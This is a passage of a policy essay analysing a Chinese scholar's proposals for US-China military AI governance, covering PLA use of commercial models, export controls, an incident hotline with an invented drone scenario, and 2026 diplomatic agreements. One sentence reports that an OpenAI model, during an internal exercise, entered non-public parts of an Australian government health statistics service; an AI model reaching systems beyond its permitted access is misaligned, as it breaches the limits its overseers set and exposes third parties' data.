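A commercial model that an army adopts is harder to place in the grid, because the same software can belong in several parts of it. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report by two US House committees on the PLA's use of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The uses range from simulated cyber attacks to software development and medical records. Procurement records also show the military seeking servers that could run such models for a command system.

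The cyber attacks fall under race and confrontation by Qi's definitions. An error in a medical record could be serious, but a hospital can test for it, so that use is closer to regulation and control. Some routine programming may be low-risk and easy to check. Qi could reasonably answer that he classifies applications, not models, and he acknowledges that different parties may see the same technology very differently. But a foreign government often has to set one policy for the whole model before it knows all the uses. The grid does not show which use should count most.

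The committees' Republican chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and critical infrastructure. They also want a standard that lets buyers identify the model inside a product. The standard would make one source of risk easier to recognise, but it would be meant to help buyers avoid Chinese models. Better information can therefore support exclusion as well as cooperation, a possibility largely missing from Qi's theory.

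American models raise a similar problem. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. A chatbot's answer is an ordinary commercial product when the company supplies it, and becomes part of a military system only later, when the company may no longer be able to see how it is used. The level of risk and how easily someone can identify it both depend on when they look and what they know about the user.

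### Qi on export controls and decoupling

Qi has written little about technology restrictions. In 2021 he argued that presenting military AI as a national technology contest only breeds distrust. His most direct comments are in the 2025 article, where he lists export controls, limits on exchanges and pressure on Chinese companies as American efforts to contain China's AI. He adds that Washington makes other countries choose sides before it will cooperate with them, citing the chip restrictions and the framework for controlling the spread of AI that the Biden administration issued in its last weeks. He ends the article by warning that excessive pursuit of one-sided advantage, technological isolation and divided standards will make risks harder to control. The 2026 essay does not discuss export controls.

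In these remarks, Qi clearly disapproves of the controls, but he does not assess whether they work, how much they harm China or how Beijing should respond. His Peking University colleague Wang Jisi (2023) goes into more detail in *The Coming Technology Picture*. Wang expected Washington to pursue "precision decoupling", restricting core technologies that China badly needs while relaxing controls on less advanced ones and on those where the two countries are level. Together with China's drive for independent innovation, this could push the two countries apart. Wang thought the trend looked unstoppable. Nothing in Qi's article commits him to this forecast.

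Qi's use of the word "decoupling" can also mislead. He applies it to cautious isolation, where the risks are low and the parties drift apart. But he discusses American chip controls, the best-known case of decoupling between the two countries, under race and confrontation, where he expects rivals to tighten technology restrictions and look for partners against each other.

Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, describes how controls meant to protect a few security-critical technologies have spread since 2022 to large parts of the semiconductor and advanced computing industries. American support for the controls has become less united, and Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a three-way standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry.

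Qi does not work out the implications of his theory for these controls, but some can be inferred. The risk from an advanced chip is high and hard to recognise, because sellers often cannot tell civilian from military use. The theory would therefore predict restrictions. It also suggests that if the two governments could reliably check who uses the chips and for what, they might relax the restrictions on some sales, moving them from race and confrontation to regulation and control. A general ban does not provide this information, and could even make Chinese military computing harder to follow by encouraging buyers to use smugglers or domestic suppliers.

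Supporters of the controls can reply, with good reason, that the aim is to reduce the danger itself by limiting the PLA's computing power. Qi's grid does not account for policies that make a rival less capable. If the controls achieve this with acceptable drawbacks, Washington may reasonably prefer them to a trade it can monitor. The theory alone cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on how well the controls work.

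Qi's point about differing perceptions may be more useful here if it also covers disagreements within a government. A contributor to the US-China Business Council's *Assessing the US-China Tech Competition* complains that Washington has not made clear whether it wants to open the Chinese market or restrict China's technological growth. Beijing could offer checks on how its companies use American chips, which might satisfy officials worried about military use but would not satisfy those who want to slow China's AI industry as a whole.

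## What Qi wants Beijing and Washington to do

In 2021 Qi divided his advice to the two governments into steps they could take soon and steps that would have to wait. The near-term steps, listed in his chapter in Kim and colleagues, were mostly talks among diplomats, military leaders, AI researchers and other scholars. They would discuss how existing international law limits military AI, the effects of private companies developing technology that armies can also use, AI-driven cyber attacks on strategic forces, and fail-safe mechanisms, which stop a faulty system from doing harm. Qi also wanted "systematic confidence-building measures", but did not describe any.

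He thought four further steps were worthwhile but not yet feasible:

- sharing AI strategies and military doctrine;
- limiting AI weapons in sensitive areas and the use of AI in strategic command, above all nuclear command;
- banning attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces and supply them with intelligence;
- keeping autonomous weapons away from missile submarines, intercontinental missiles and other forces that a country needs for a second strike.

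The bans on attacking command systems and strategic forces most directly address the danger that a country will lose confidence in its second strike, but they would be hard to verify. An underwater drone that follows a submarine in peacetime behaves much like one preparing to sink it, and a government that relied on the ban might discover a violation too late.

Neither ban appears in the 2026 essay. Qi now proposes regular high-level talks, possibly a code of conduct, and a crisis channel. He hopes the two countries might later share some testing methods and safety information, much less than the exchange of doctrine he once had in mind. The new list is more realistic, but it deals mainly with accidents and misunderstandings. It would do little to reassure a Chinese planner who correctly believes American sensors are getting better at finding mobile missiles.

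### A channel for checking anomalies

Qi models his proposed channel on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but gives it a smaller job. Officials would use it to establish whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, whether a system is working badly or somebody has faked the signals, and whether the trouble is confined to one place or spreading to other systems. They would leave blame for later. With a short template, officials would not have to negotiate during a crisis over what to disclose.

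An invented incident shows how this might work. At 02:10, six American surveillance drones coordinated by AI software leave their patrol over the South China Sea and turn towards Hainan, the island where China bases missile submarines. Chinese officers cannot tell whether the drones have malfunctioned or are testing the island's defences, so they send a query at 02:25. The Americans answer ten minutes later under Qi's five headings.

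| Item in the template | American reply | Use to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | Began at 02:10 and is continuing | Officers can compare this with their own radar record |
| Affected sector | One maritime patrol of six drones | The Americans believe the fault is local |
| Confidence in attribution | Low; a software fault and outside interference are both possible | Washington is not yet accusing anyone |
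| Signs of spoofing | Two drones report satellite positions 40 km from where their other instruments place them | Somebody may have sent false navigation signals |
| Containment steps | Operators have ordered the drones back and grounded others with the same software | Officers can watch whether the drones turn |

The reply is useful only if China has reason to believe it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officers start with a 20% suspicion that the flight is deliberate. An American commander who was testing the island's defences would also report a malfunction, so the message alone should leave the suspicion at 20%. What the drones do next is better evidence. If drones turn back in eight out of ten real malfunctions but only one out of ten deliberate probes, seeing them turn back reduces the suspicion to about 3%. If they fly on, it rises to about 53%, even though the Americans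 may be telling the truth and have lost control. The containment steps are therefore probably the most valuable item in Qi's template, provided the other side can observe them.

### Would either side use it?

Washington and Moscow did use their hotline when the stakes were high. Dong Ting, a researcher at the Tsinghua center, tells the hotline's history in the same Chinese collection as Qi's essay. During the Cuban missile crisis, decoding one of Khrushchev's key letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in 1963 and used it during the 1967 and 1973 Middle East wars and the 1971 India-Pakistan war. Dong thinks it resolved none of their basic quarrels but gave leaders a few hours in which they did not have to react.

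China and the United States have a poorer record. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, writing in Kim and colleagues, says that the two countries' working group on cyber issues broke down after the US Justice Department indicted five alleged PLA hackers in May 2014. He adds that they most need such a group when tension is highest. The US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security set up a hotline in 2016, but in 2021 Segal still found no crisis line designed for cyberspace. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel would be little help with the drones off Hainan if either side stopped using it during a dispute.

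Qi's narrow design might make messages easier to answer. Replying to a factual question about a drone concedes less than taking a call from a defence secretary who wants an explanation, and specialists could do it without their leaders. But the template includes "preliminary confidence in attribution", so a reply can still assign blame. Saying that the other side is probably not responsible would calm a crisis, but an honest report of 70% confidence that it is responsible would be an accusation. Reporting the kind of cause, such as a fault or outside interference, without naming a culprit would be safer.

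Candour also carries a military risk. In the invented incident, China's query shows how quickly it noticed the drones. The American reply shows how well false signals work against them, so if China sent those signals, it learns how effective its attack was. The risk is greater with nuclear systems, because a country that admits its early-warning software has failed tells its rival that this is a good time to strike. China has a particular reason to stay quiet. Kim writes that its nuclear strategy relies on opacity to strengthen deterrence. Late or empty replies are more likely than lies, because a country caught lying would have no credibility in the next crisis.

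At an event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the two sides start with "selective sharing", exchanging limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and build from there. This would work better for accidents at AI companies than for military accidents, where the useful facts are usually secret.

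### Human control and no first use

Qi sees Xi and Biden's agreement that people must keep control of nuclear weapons as a political foundation for further work. He dates the agreement to December 2024 in both languages, but the presidents met in November. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center, gives the correct month in the same collection, published in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

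Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits there. Sun instead proposes dividing nuclear weapon systems and possible conflicts into separate steps, looking for the risks in each, and agreeing on red lines. Qi's 2021 proposal for restraint in nuclear command is compatible with this. Sun's method would even fit Qi's worry that AI is spread throughout the command system.

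Qi and Sun differ more over timing. Sun advises the governments not to rush into substantive military talks, and first to extend the principle they have already accepted to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and to other strategic weapons. Qi's channel would need such talks almost at once, because officers on both sides would have to agree on what counts as an anomaly.

Qi also recommends no-first-use arrangements, in which nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This is his one proposal about nuclear doctrine. It appears in his Chinese text and in the English edition of the Tsinghua collection, but not in the English version on the website China-US Focus.

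Such a promise would be hard to obtain. China already has a no-first-use policy, but Kim notes that its nuclear modernization has made many American policymakers sceptical of it. Washington has avoided the same pledge because its allies rely on American nuclear protection. Even if both sides promised sincerely, either could still attack the other's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, which would put the victim under pressure to break its promise. No first use would work better alongside the ban on attacking strategic forces that Qi proposed in 2021 and left out in 2026.

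### Shared principles and unofficial talks

Qi writes that Chinese and American principles for military AI are not fundamentally at odds "in spirit". For the United States, he cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before deployment. For China, he cites policy papers that call for prudence, human control and avoiding an arms race. He describes the Chinese approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", which is odd because the only review procedure he describes is American. Both governments can support human control and still disagree about whether an officer must approve each shot.

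Qi wants the two countries to support international rules through the United Nations or the five permanent members of its Security Council. At first, he would accept a principle that militaries should use AI-enabled weapons only under certain conditions and in certain ways. No military could violate this principle until someone specified the conditions, and Qi admits that it lacks complete benchmarks.

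Stronger measures have little political support. In November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, argued that the two countries see the risks too differently, and have too little data, to treat AI as an arms control problem. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

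Qi's third proposal in 2026 is to expand Track II dialogue and joint research, and to keep bureaucratic barriers from stopping the results reaching the people who make military decisions. He says that such talks have already had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. In the dialogue between Brookings and the Tsinghua center, each side has at least published three reports on AI terminology, which the channel he proposes would need.

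The English and Chinese versions of Qi's own template differ in places. An American officer might take "affected sector" to mean a stretch of sea, while the Chinese version, 受影响部门, suggests a department or branch. "Spoofed" becomes 遭到伪装, which is closer to "disguised". Sorting out such differences during an incident would take up some of the time the channel is supposed to save.

### What the governments have agreed since May 2026

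Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first session had taken place within a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States that week, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The official announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

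The incident channel resembles Qi's proposal but seems to have a different purpose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Qi's channel would also let a government ask about something it had seen the other's forces do.

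One real incident might fit Bessent's description. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Washington could have used the channel to explain that this was not an American cyber attack. It is less clear whether the channel would cover drones flying towards Hainan.

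By mid-November the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Placing the dialogue within trade talks also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the discussion of AI. Many of the contributors to Kim and colleagues wanted to protect talks on strategic stability from other disputes. A forum run by trade officials might not include the PLA or the Pentagon, whose officers would have to supply most of the facts in Qi's template.

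Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it would cover both a missile defence system that must fire within seconds and software that orders spare parts. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every shot or that someone set the rules months earlier. Even requiring an officer to approve every shot would not answer Qi's objection that the machine has already shaped what the officer sees.
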